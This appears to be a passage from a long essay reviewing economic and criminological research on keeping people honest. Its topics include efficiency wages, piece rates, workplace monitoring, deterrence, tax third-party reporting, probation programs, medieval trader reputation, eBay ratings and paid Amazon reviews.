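Agents can also fake the measured result without doing the work, as Wells Fargo's branch staff did when they opened fake accounts. Holmström notes that the bank made only about $2.6 million from these accounts but paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found cheating on the 2009 test at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and found that 178 teachers and principals had been correcting pupils' answers.

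A firm can also forbid its staff to do private business in office hours, or give measurable tasks to one employee and unmeasurable ones to another. Both reduce the temptation to neglect unmeasured work, without requiring the firm to measure more.

### A job worth keeping

A fixed salary can still discipline an employee if she would hate to lose it. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) analyses workers who can shirk and employers who sometimes catch and dismiss them. Dismissal wouldn't deter a worker who could get an equally good job the next day. A self-interested worker works honestly only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what she would lose, is at least as large as what she gains by shirking.

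Suppose shirking is worth £100 a week to a warehouse worker, and each week he shirks he has a 5% chance of being caught and fired. To keep him from shirking, the job must be worth at least £2,000 more to him than being out of work. If his employer halves the inspections, so that the chance falls to 2.5%, that difference must be at least £4,000. High pay and close monitoring can therefore replace each other, and a firm that finds monitoring expensive should pay above the going rate.

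If every firm raises wages this way, none has an advantage over other employers, but the higher wages reduce the number of jobs. Shapiro and Stiglitz argued that the resulting unemployment deters shirking, since a dismissed worker has to wait for new work. But it also harms many people who never shirked. Firms could instead ask new employees to post a bond that they forfeit if caught shirking, but few employees have the money, and a dishonest employer could invent an offence to keep the bond.

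Peter Cappelli and Keith Chauvin (1991) found support for the theory at the plants of a large American manufacturer. The company paid similar wages everywhere, so its jobs were more attractive in low-wage areas, and plants there dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary offences. In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?* (2012), Clara Chen and Tatiana Sandino found that retail stores paying more than their competitors lost less to employee theft. Better pay might also attract more honest applicants or make staff feel fairly treated, so neither result shows that fear of dismissal was the reason. It is harder to say whether higher salaries reduce bribery among officials, because a bribe can be many times a salary.

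The wage premium works best against small, repeated cheating, where an employee risks a valuable job for a modest gain. Its main weakness is that a treasurer who can take £80,000 in one afternoon, or who is emigrating next week, has little reason to care about her future salary. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, workers who expect to leave soon need higher wages to stay honest.

### What happened in real workplaces

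The best-known evidence on pay for results comes from Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windshields. In 1994 and 1995 it switched its installers from hourly wages to pay per windshield. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits rose too. About half of the increase in output came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest came from fast installers joining or staying. In an earlier working paper, Lazear estimated that workers received about half of their own productivity gain as higher pay.

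Windshields suit piece rates unusually well because they are easy to count and a badly installed one leaks or cracks. Safelite could trace a faulty windshield to the installer, who had to replace it in his own time. This gave the company a way to measure quality as well as speed, which the Chinese factories evidently lacked.

In *Incentives Work* (2012), Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested pay and monitoring together in single-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, India. In 57 of 113 schools, chosen at random, a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day with a camera that stamped the date and time. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 for every day beyond the tenth. The other teachers earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and could in theory lose their jobs for poor attendance.

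On unannounced visits, the researchers found 42% of teachers absent in the ordinary schools and 21% in the camera schools. Pupils' test scores in the camera schools rose by 0.17 standard deviations after a year. The teachers there were just as likely to be teaching when present, so they hadn't made up for better attendance by teaching less. Much as the economists' model would suggest, teachers who had missed so many days that they could hardly earn a bonus that month often stayed away until the next month began.

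A similar program for government nurses in the same district failed. Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster reported in 2008 that attendance improved at first, when the nurses stood to lose pay for unexplained absences. Then the local health administration began excusing more and more absences, and after 16 months the program had no effect. The time stamps still worked, but the officials responsible for docking pay didn't want to do it.

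*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Bradley Staats, Hengchen Dai and colleagues, 2017) examined monitoring without pay attached in 71 American hospital units. Staff wore radio badges that recorded whether they cleaned their hands when they should have. Compliance rose substantially on average, though much more in some units than in others, and later began to decline. In units that switched the system off, compliance fell below its pre-monitoring level.

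Compliance fell below its old level after monitoring stopped, which suggests that some staff had stopped thinking of clean hands as their own responsibility. A return to the old level would have suggested only that they had never formed a habit. But hospitals didn't choose at random which units would stop monitoring, and the units that did may have had other problems.

Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied cheating directly, working with a company whose 768 employees phoned potential donors to a nonprofit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Callers had an incentive to record pledges that donors hadn't made, and the company phoned some donors back to check. During the experiment, the company varied how much of this checking callers noticed, while secretly continuing to check.

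Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) report in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* that a significant fraction of employees cheated more when they thought the company was checking less, as a calculating cheat would, but a substantial share didn't respond at all. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, those who cheated more when they expected less checking tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. Unfair treatment may have made them less honest, but people who cheat also have a motive to think badly of the company they are cheating.

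The call centre therefore needed to monitor only some of its staff, but it couldn't easily have identified them beforehand. How workers were paid also mattered. In another call-centre experiment, *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, more than 80 workers made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying them according to how they ranked against each other raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers.

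### The hidden cost of control

If some employees are honest without supervision, supervising them could make them less honest. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, an agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received twice that number. Before the agent decided, the principal chose whether to require a minimum gift, which was 10 points in one version.

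Agents gave an average of 23 points when the principal left them free and 17.5 when he imposed a minimum of 10. A minimum of 5 lowered the average even more, from about 25 to 12. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because the extra points it forced from selfish agents offset what the generous ones held back. Many agents said they had taken the minimum as a sign of distrust. Most principals seem to have expected this reaction. A purely selfish agent gives 10 points under the 10-point minimum and nothing without it, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose it, but only 29% did.

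In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions four times with 476 participants. They too found that many agents gave less under control, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the gain from forcing selfish agents to give something. So control does offend people, at least in this game, but it doesn't necessarily leave the principal worse off.

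The game also makes control look unusually insulting, because the points belong to the agent and the rule amounts to demanding a larger gift. A club that asks its treasurer for receipts is protecting its own money, and she may see that as ordinary prudence. The agents also had no colleagues, whereas an honest cashier may welcome a check that prevents others from stealing and clears her when money goes missing.

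Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012) and found that incentives often weakened good motives and less often strengthened them. They describe four ways in which it happens:

- An incentive tells the agent something about the principal, for instance that he doesn't trust her or expects the task to be unpleasant.
- It changes what kind of decision she thinks she is making. Fines for parents who collect their children late from day care are the usual example, because parents can treat the fine as a price.
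- It makes her feel controlled, and she resists.
- Over time, it changes the values she learns.

An incentive can work even if it crowds out some of an employee's own motivation. If a bonus would add ten hours of work from someone who cared only about money, but the employee's loss of enthusiasm takes away four, the employer still gains six. The bonus backfires only if the lost enthusiasm takes away more work than the money adds. That is most likely when the bonus is small and the employee was already working hard for other reasons.

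Incentives can also strengthen a good motive, which tends to happen when people see the penalty as fair and as having a moral point. In experiments on shared funds, players often contribute more after other group members fine them, even though the person imposing the fine gains little from it. In 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, Ireland introduced a 15-cent tax on plastic shopping bags, and within weeks people were using about 94% fewer bags. Because the tax was so small, disapproval probably contributed to the drop.

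### Electronic monitoring

Software has made it cheap to watch employees all day. In the standard model, this should benefit everyone because it reduces noise. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, published in 2025, found that 90% of American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure averaged 79% across the four European countries and was 40% in Japan. Most of the managers surveyed thought the software improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about it, such as not knowing who was accountable when it was wrong.

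Managers' opinions are weak evidence that monitoring works. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples with 23,461 participants, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no sign that electronic monitoring improved performance on average, but they found that it increased stress. Employees minded less when employers were open about the monitoring and kept it unintrusive. These averages combine very different systems, and the hospital badges show that monitoring can change behaviour a good deal when it records exactly the act that matters.

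Much workplace software records something easier to measure, such as keystrokes or mouse movements. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees who, it said, had simulated keyboard activity to look busy. As with the fake accounts, but on a smaller scale, employees could satisfy the measure without doing the work.

Monitoring may even encourage people to break rules. Chase Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers think surveillance makes people feel less responsible for their conduct, and they found a weaker effect among employees who felt that their employer treated them fairly. The cheating was minor and nobody's job depended on it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether cameras deter theft from a till.

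Whether a person or an algorithm does the monitoring also seems to matter. In experiments that Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published in 2024, people who thought an algorithm was evaluating them complained more and came up with fewer ideas than people who thought a person was. The difference largely disappeared when participants believed the purpose was to help them improve. A firm can tell its staff that this is the purpose, but they will notice if it then uses the recordings to decide whom to dismiss.

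## Does threatened punishment produce compliance?

A camera over the till worries a thief only if being filmed leads to punishment. An employer can dismiss him, and the state can also fine or imprison him. Lawmakers who want to stop an offence often begin by raising the penalty. They are relying on deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a penalty for it.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave economists their standard model of deterrence. Gary Becker assumed that criminals choose as everyone else does, but face different costs and benefits. Suppose a person cares only about how things turn out on average. If *g* is what he gains by offending, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the cost of the punishment to him, he offends when

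*g* > *p* × *f*

Suppose a passenger could save £8 by not buying a train ticket. A 1% chance of a £1,000 fine has an expected cost of £10, so he buys the ticket. A 50% chance of a £20 fine has the same expected cost and should deter him equally well. But the railway needs to check only 1% of journeys to make the first threat, compared with 50% for the second.

Becker concluded that if offenders think like the passenger, society loses least by cutting the chance of conviction almost to zero and raising the punishment to match. He suggested that similar reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly.

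Most people also dislike risk, which should make the rare £1,000 fine an even stronger deterrent than the frequent £20 one. Yet judges had long believed that criminals respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size, and early statistics on American felonies mostly supported this belief. Becker showed that his model could account for this only if offenders enjoy risk. Later researchers have found more ordinary explanations.

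### Why the likelier penalty works better

One explanation is that people care less about the distant future. If each year matters a fifth less to a burglar than the year before, a ten-year sentence is about as bad to him as 4.5 years counted in full, and a twenty-year sentence is about as bad as 4.9. Doubling the sentence therefore adds only about 11% to the threat, while doubling the chance of conviction doubles it.

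People also learn about risks from experience, which can mislead them. At a 1% risk of being caught, about 60% of passengers who dodge the fare fifty times never meet an inspector, and they may decide that inspectors hardly exist. At a 50% risk, only about 3% get away with it five times in a row. But Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes the opposite error, a tendency to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, which could make small increases in policing unusually effective. The same tendency would make the rare £1,000 fine more frightening, so misjudging risk doesn't always make the likelier penalty the stronger deterrent.

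Many people don't know what the penalty for a crime is, so it can't deter them. A California legislative committee found in 1968 that the public hadn't noticed the state's heavier sentences for violent crime.

Finally, much of the punishment comes from people other than the judge. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, points out that someone who is arrested can lose the respect of family and friends, and standing at work, whatever the court later decides. A club treasurer arrested for theft might lose most of her friends there that week, whether she is later sentenced to six months or two years.

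Making punishment more likely may also fail to deter offenders, because they may not know that the risk has risen. According to *Arrested Development*, several studies have looked for a relationship between the real risk of punishment and the risk that people perceive, and none has found one. If that is right, police may solve more burglaries without making burglars more afraid of being caught. Daniel Nagin, who also ran the call-centre experiment on cheating, attributes most deterrence to police whom offenders can see. A burglar can see an officer on the corner even though he doesn't know what share of burglaries the police solve.

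### Fear or locked doors?

Long prison sentences can reduce crime even if they deter no one, because a burglar in prison can't break into houses. Criminologists call this incapacitation. Early studies that compared crime rates with imprisonment rates couldn't separate this effect from deterrence. They also couldn't show whether punishment was affecting crime or crime was affecting punishment.

Researchers can get around both problems by comparing offending just before and just after people turn 18. A Florida teenager who steals a car the day after his 18th birthday goes to an adult court and faces a much harsher penalty than he would have two days earlier. If harsher penalties deter crime, offending should drop abruptly at 18, before the courts have had time to lock many more people up. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for such a drop in individual crime histories and found almost none.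 Randi Hjalmarsson found that young American men's estimate of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they became subject to adult courts, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Very large increases in punishment may deter crime somewhat better. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years to life. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. Arrests were about 20% lower among those with two strikes, but imprisoning people for so long probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

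The evidence on policing is stronger. During terrorism alerts in Washington in 2002 and 2003, the number of police around the Mall reportedly rose by half, and crime there fell. Since the alerts had nothing to do with local crime, the extra police very likely caused the drop. In Minneapolis, researchers roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

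In *Deterrence*, a review for economists, Nagin (2013) concluded that more visible policing consistently deters crime, but that lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) also found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. A review by the psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

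The punishment still matters. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a guide from the US Justice Department's research agency, calls being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", but being caught would deter few people if nothing followed. In a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines, an imminent threat of even a short jail term worked very well. Nagin infers that the first days in prison deter a good deal and that extra years on a long sentence add little. He also notes that almost all the evidence that more likely punishment deters crime concerns the chance of arrest. Hardly anyone has tested whether making prison more likely after an arrest also deters it.

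Most of these studies concern street crime, so they are poor evidence about betrayal. When the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Police patrols had never been much of a threat to embezzlers, whose risk is that someone will check the books.

### Income that someone else reports

Suppose a Danish plumber owes 40 kroner in tax on 100 kroner of income, and would have to pay 80 if he hid the income and the tax authorities found out. By Becker's rule, he should hide it whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. Tax authorities audit far fewer than half of returns, so it seems nearly everyone should cheat, yet people pay most of the tax they owe. Some economists concluded that taxpayers must be honest or unusually afraid of risk.

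In *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, Kleven and colleagues (2011) reached a different answer from an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves received letters threatening an audit.

The first round of audits found that evasion was around 0.3% for income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported to the tax authority, compared with around 40% for income for which the authority relied on the taxpayer's own report. Third parties report most Danish income, so evasion was modest overall.

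Independent reporting works by raising *p*. If the plumber's employer reports paying him 300,000 kroner and he declares 250,000, a computer can find the discrepancy without an auditor opening the file. His chance of getting caught is close to 100%, even if the authority audits hardly anyone. If a neighbour pays him cash for mending a tap, there is no second report, and an auditor has to find the missing money. The audit rate is therefore a reasonable estimate of *p* for the cash but far too low for the wages.

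The experiment tested this explanation in its second year. People who had been audited or had received a letter threatening an audit declared more self-reported income. Neither audits nor letters affected how much people declared of the income that third parties reported, as one would expect if people already could not hide it. Letters saying that an audit was certain had a larger effect than letters saying that half the recipients would be audited.

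A difference in character wouldn't explain why the threats affected only one kind of income, though wage earners could still be more honest than the self-employed, and people who want to evade tax may choose work that pays in cash. It is harder to explain why taxpayers declared more than half of the income they could have hidden, as far as auditors could tell, when by the plumber's arithmetic they should have declared none. The auditors will have missed some cash, so the true rate of evasion was probably higher. Some taxpayers may have overestimated the risk, and others presumably thought they ought to pay.

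The method fails if the two reports aren't independent. For example, a builder and his employer can both save tax if they agree to report a low wage and settle the rest in cash. In other work, Kleven and two colleagues argue that such collusion is hard to sustain in a large firm, because any one of hundreds of employees could expose it.

### Swift, certain and mild

If likelihood and speed matter more than severity, courts should be able to get more compliance with milder punishments. Hawaii tried this with people on probation, who stay out of prison as long as they keep to conditions such as avoiding drugs. In ordinary probation there, officers often let violations pile up until a judge sent the offender to prison for years. Much like the railway's £1,000 fine, the penalty was severe but unlikely to follow any one violation.

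In HOPE, a probation program that Judge Steven Alm began in 2004, a judge first warned probationers that every violation would have consequences. They took frequent random drug tests, and anyone who failed one or missed an appointment quickly went to jail, usually for a few days. In a randomized trial of 493 probationers, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman found that 21% of those in HOPE were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. Judges revoked the probation of 7% of the HOPE group and 15% of the ordinary probation group.

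Other courts adopted the idea quickly. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that assesses trials of social programs, 28 American states had HOPE or a similar program by January 2015. *Project HOPE* (2016) mentions at least 160 replications in the United States.

The federal government also paid for a larger trial, partly to test whether Hawaii's results would hold elsewhere. It took place in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, according to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department database. Lattimore and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned just over 1,500 probationers to HOPE or to probation as usual. They reported in *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* that, overall, HOPE did not reduce arrests, new convictions or revocations, and that it cost more. A separate experiment in Delaware found no benefit either. Even *Experimental Findings on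 HOPE Probation*, from New York University's Marron Institute, where Hawken and Kleiman later worked, called the results "not especially favorable".

HOPE's defenders argue that the new sites copied its schedule of punishments but not everything else that made it work. Alm stressed fairness and good relationships between probationers and their officers, as well as quick spells in jail. Defenders also say that ordinary probation elsewhere may have been stricter than Hawaii's, which would leave less room for improvement.

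Neither explanation fits the four-site trial very well, though both are possible. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), rated the sites' delivery of the program as good to excellent. Ordinary probation differed from site to site, yet the results were consistent. If HOPE works only under a judge like Alm, most courts can't use it.

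Courts clearly can't expect swift, certain and mild punishment to produce large results everywhere. But the failure is no reason to go back to rare, heavy punishment. Many probationers are addicted to drugs, and those who can't stop using them may not respond to any schedule of penalties.

### A fine for late parents

In one well-known case, a small and nearly certain penalty increased the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents roughly doubled at those six centres and hardly changed at the other four.

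Becker's rule predicts the opposite, because detection is almost certain when the teacher sees every late parent, and a fine of 10 shekels should deter more than no fine. One interpretation, which gave the paper *A Fine Is a Price* its title, is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, and the fine removed this reason to be punctual by making them think they were buying an extra hour.

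But Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have worried that the centre would expel their child. Once the owner set the fine at 10 shekels, they knew that the worst consequence was a small payment. When the centres abolished the fine after the sixteenth week, parents kept coming late, which fits either explanation.

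A fine of 200 shekels would presumably have made parents collect their children on time. Like a small bonus, a small fine is most likely to backfire where people were already behaving well. If an employer replaces an unspoken rule against private use of the company van with a £5 charge, employees may start taking the van every weekend.

### Do people obey rules they think are fair?

Tyler thinks people obey the law mainly because they accept the authority of the police and courts, and that researchers who study penalties miss this. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had a right to be obeyed reported breaking the law less often, even after he allowed for how likely they thought punishment was.

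People's view of the authorities depended less on whether they had won or lost than on how officials had treated them. They wanted a chance to explain themselves, a neutral decision, respect, and some sign that the official meant well. Tyler calls this procedural justice. If he is right, procedural justice has a great advantage over deterrence, because a driver who accepts the speed limit as legitimate keeps to it even on an empty road at night.

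Much of the evidence is correlational, however, as Nagin and Cody Telep emphasized in a 2017 review. A young man who often breaks the law may think the police unfair because they keep arresting him. An impulsive or hostile temperament could also cause both the offences and the low opinion of the police. The same doubt applied to the call-centre workers who cheated and thought their employer unfair. Tyler asked the same people twice, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and he still relied on their own accounts of their offences.

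Experiments with respectful policing have given mixed results. In Queensland, police at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script designed to be respectful and explain the test's purpose, and drivers afterwards thought better of them. When researchers tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' opinions of the police got slightly worse. Both trials relied on drivers' answers to questionnaires.

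David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring conduct. They studied 120 crime hot spots in three American cities and gave about a week's training in procedural justice to the officers at half of them, chosen at random. The trained officers made far fewer arrests than the others, and recorded crime at their hot spots was 14% lower. Residents there were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they didn't rate the police as significantly more legitimate. Fairer policing may therefore have reduced crime without changing residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police, which Tyler thinks makes people obey.

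## How does reputation let strangers trust each other?

An eleventh-century merchant in Cairo who sent pepper to an agent in Sicily could expect little help from the police if the agent kept the money. But he could tell other merchants, and if they stopped dealing with the agent too, the agent might lose his livelihood for stealing one shipment. Reputation deters betrayal through the threat of a penalty, as a fine does, but the penalty comes from people who had no part in the original deal.

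### When honesty pays

Suppose a trader earns 3 in each round he deals honestly. If he cheats once, he earns 5 in that round. If other traders find out, they shun him from then on and he earns only 1 a round. He values each round at 0.9 of the one before, perhaps because he has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the trade after each round.

Cheating gains him 2 now. If it becomes known, it costs him 2 in every later round. Those later rounds are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9 rounds at today's value. If *q* is the probability that cheating becomes known, honesty pays when

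2 ≤ 9 × *q* × 2

so *q* must be at least 1/9, or about 0.11. The trader stays honest even if eight out of nine cheats get away with it, because he has so much to lose.

The result depends heavily on how much he values his future in the trade. If he values the next round at only 0.8 of this one, *q* must be at least 0.25 to keep him honest. At 0.5, exposure must be certain, and below that even certain exposure won't deter him. It also won't deter him if the prize is large enough. If cheating once paid 25 instead of 5, he would gain 22 and lose at most 18, so he would cheat even if everyone were sure to find out.

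News of cheating also has to reach people other than the victim. Suppose the trader's income comes equally from ten partners, and only the one he cheats drops him. He then loses 0.2 a round instead of 2, and these losses are worth 1.8 in total. That is less than the 2 he gains by cheating, so he will cheat even a partner who is sure to notice.

Reputation lets strangers trust a trader only if there is a shared record of who has cheated and the trader has valuable future business to lose. The trader must also keep the same identity, since nobody can shun a cheat who comes back under another name. People he never harmed must also be willing to refuse to deal with him.

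### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example is the Maghribis, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean. Historians know them from the Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. A merchant in Fustat relied on agents in Tunisia or Sicily to sell his goods, and he couldn't see what price they received.

In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) defends his long-standing argument that these merchants kept agents honest by sharing news and refusing to hire anyone known to have cheated another Maghribi. He calls this arrangement a coalition.

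Greif explains why a merchant would refuse to hire a capable agent who had cheated only other merchants. If everyone expects that nobody will hire a known cheat, he has little left to lose, so he has more reason than other agents to cheat his next employer. Any merchant is then better off hiring someone else, even if he lacks public spirit and doesn't think cheats have worse characters. But if merchants expect only the victim to refuse to hire him, an agent who cheated someone else still has as much to lose as any other agent, and they have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks this second expectation prevailed among the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who relied more on courts.

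Several letters fit his account. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo sold another merchant's pepper cheaply, later sold his own for more, and shared the gain although no law obliged him to. When a merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money withheld it.

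This last sanction works only against agents who also trade with their own money. Greif found that 71% of the Maghribi traders acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in Genoa.

The historian Jessica Goldberg found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network afterwards. Merchants who punish someone because of a rumour can ruin an innocent man, and no appeal court can order them to trade with him again.

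Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, rejected Greif's account. They argued that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. They accepted that some Maghribis formed a network of trusted associates who put informal pressure on one another, but thought European merchants did much the same.

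The dispute is partly about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie took Abūn's letter to mean that someone had accused him in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. He also counts at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over agency in all the evidence his critics cite, and says they mention one of those lawsuits 13 times. In one collection of 745 documents, he finds at most six court papers that might concern such disputes.

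Edwards and Ogilvie object that the Geniza was a store for papers in Hebrew script, so records from Muslim courts would be missing. Greif answers that it also contains many papers in Arabic script, and that merchants who filled their letters with business news would have mentioned their lawsuits. Even so, the count of lawsuits can't show whether the courts were effective because, as Greif points out, very few cases may reach either a court that deters cheating or one that nobody thinks worth using.

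Yaḥyā's case suggests that courts and reputation worked together. His accuser had appealed to a court several times without getting his money. When he appealed again, he threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done unless the court resolved the matter.

Greif seems right that reputation mattered a great deal, and some of the specialists his critics rely on agree. It is less clear that the Maghribis formed one group that punished cheats together. The legal scholar Bernstein studied more than 200 of their letters and proposed a looser structure, in which clusters of traders had links to other clusters (*Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, 2019). She argues that such a network could have supported their trade with little or no use of public courts, though this does not establish that it did.

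### Judges and diamond dealers

Gossip fails when there are too many traders to keep track of. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model, inspired by the medieval fairs of Champagne, in which a private judge keeps the records. They called him the law merchant. Traders meet a new partner each time, and each deal goes as follows:

1. Each trader can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
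2. They trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A victim of cheating can bring a case, at some further cost, but only if he paid for the check beforehand.
4. The judge awards damages, which the cheat can pay or refuse to pay.
5. If the cheat refuses, the judge records it and tells anyone who asks.

The judge can't seize anything. A cheat pays the damages because he would lose future deals if he didn't. Traders pay to check a partner's record because they couldn't sue otherwise, and a partner who knew this would cheat them. In the model, selfish people therefore have a reason to keep the record up to date and to act on it, as long as the fees are small compared with the profits from trade.

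The judge has his own interests too, and he could demand bribes from honest traders in return for a clean record. Milgrom and his co-authors argue that the prospect of losing future fees can restrain him. Their model is less reliable as history because, as Edwards and Ogilvie pointed out in 2012, the counts of Champagne provided officials and courts that could use force to uphold contracts.

New York's diamond dealers come closer to the model. In a 1992 study, Bernstein described how they sold valuable stones on credit with little more than a handshake. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club had to take disputes to its own arbitrators. The club kept a case secret if the losing dealer paid. Otherwise, it publicized his default and informed diamond exchanges in other countries, which made it hard for him to start again in Antwerp or Tel Aviv.

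Secrecy gave a dealer a strong reason to pay promptly. But the club didn't rely on reputation alone, because American courts would enforce an arbitrator's award. Many dealers also belonged to close Orthodox Jewish communities, where a man who defaulted on a colleague could lose much more than business.

### What is a good name worth on eBay?

Buyers on the auction site eBay usually had to pay before the seller sent anything. The seller was often someone in another state whom they knew only by a screen name. After each sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. Beside everything a seller offered, eBay displayed his score, which was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones.

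Established sellers often charge more, but that may be because they write better descriptions or have better goods. To separate reputation from skill, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues worked with John Swanson, a postcard dealer with an eBay score above 2,000 (*The value of reputation on eBay*, 2006). Swanson sorted vintage postcards into matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names with no history. He gave customers the same service under every name.

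In the 198 pairs that the researchers analysed, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names. Taking price into account as well, they estimated that buyers would pay the established seller about 8% more, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 20%.

Suppose a dealer sells 100 lots a month at $15 each. An 8% premium is worth about $120 a month to him, so he would be foolish to lose it by keeping one buyer's $15 and sending nothing. But a dealer who plans to quit has no future premium to protect, and can take $1,500 from his last month's customers. The experiment measured how much more buyers pay a seller with a good reputation. Because the same honest dealer ran every account, it doesn't show how many sellers think this way or whether needing a good reputation keeps them honest.

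Ratings are useful only if they distinguish good sellers from bad ones. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that sellers received negative ratings only 1% of the time. Some dissatisfied buyers kept quiet because the seller could retaliate with a bad rating. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels documented this retaliation in a 2013 paper. In laboratory markets, they found that ratings became more informative when players couldn't see each other's rating before giving their own, or when buyers could also rate sellers without being rated in return. eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers in 2008.

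Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) measured the quality of sellers by the share of all their sales that received a positive rating, including sales where the buyer left no rating. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales and received one negative rating, but one has 70 positive ratings and the other has 40. The usual measure, which ignores buyers who leave no rating, gives them scores of 99% and 98%. Counting every sale gives them 70% and 40%. Nosko and Tadelis worked with eBay to show sellers with high scores on the new measure more prominently in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site.

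### Fake reviews

Sellers can also buy good reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. It found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, each with around 16,000 members. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

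The method got around several of Amazon's defences. Because the reviewers had bought the product, Amazon labelled their reviews as verified purchases. Sellers had them find the product by searching for it, not through a link that Amazon might trace, and typically asked them to wait ten days before posting.

Sherry He and colleagues followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers they had seen soliciting paid reviews. After the sellers bought reviews, the number posted each week roughly doubled and sales rose. Average ratings also rose, but only for two to four weeks. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had made their extra sales.

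Sellers might buy fake reviews just when they are cutting prices or advertising, so higher sales alone don't show that the reviews worked. The researchers therefore compared sellers who bought reviews just before a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk with other sellers who bought reviews. The two groups otherwise behaved alike, but the first benefited much less from the reviews, which indicated that fake reviews increase sales.

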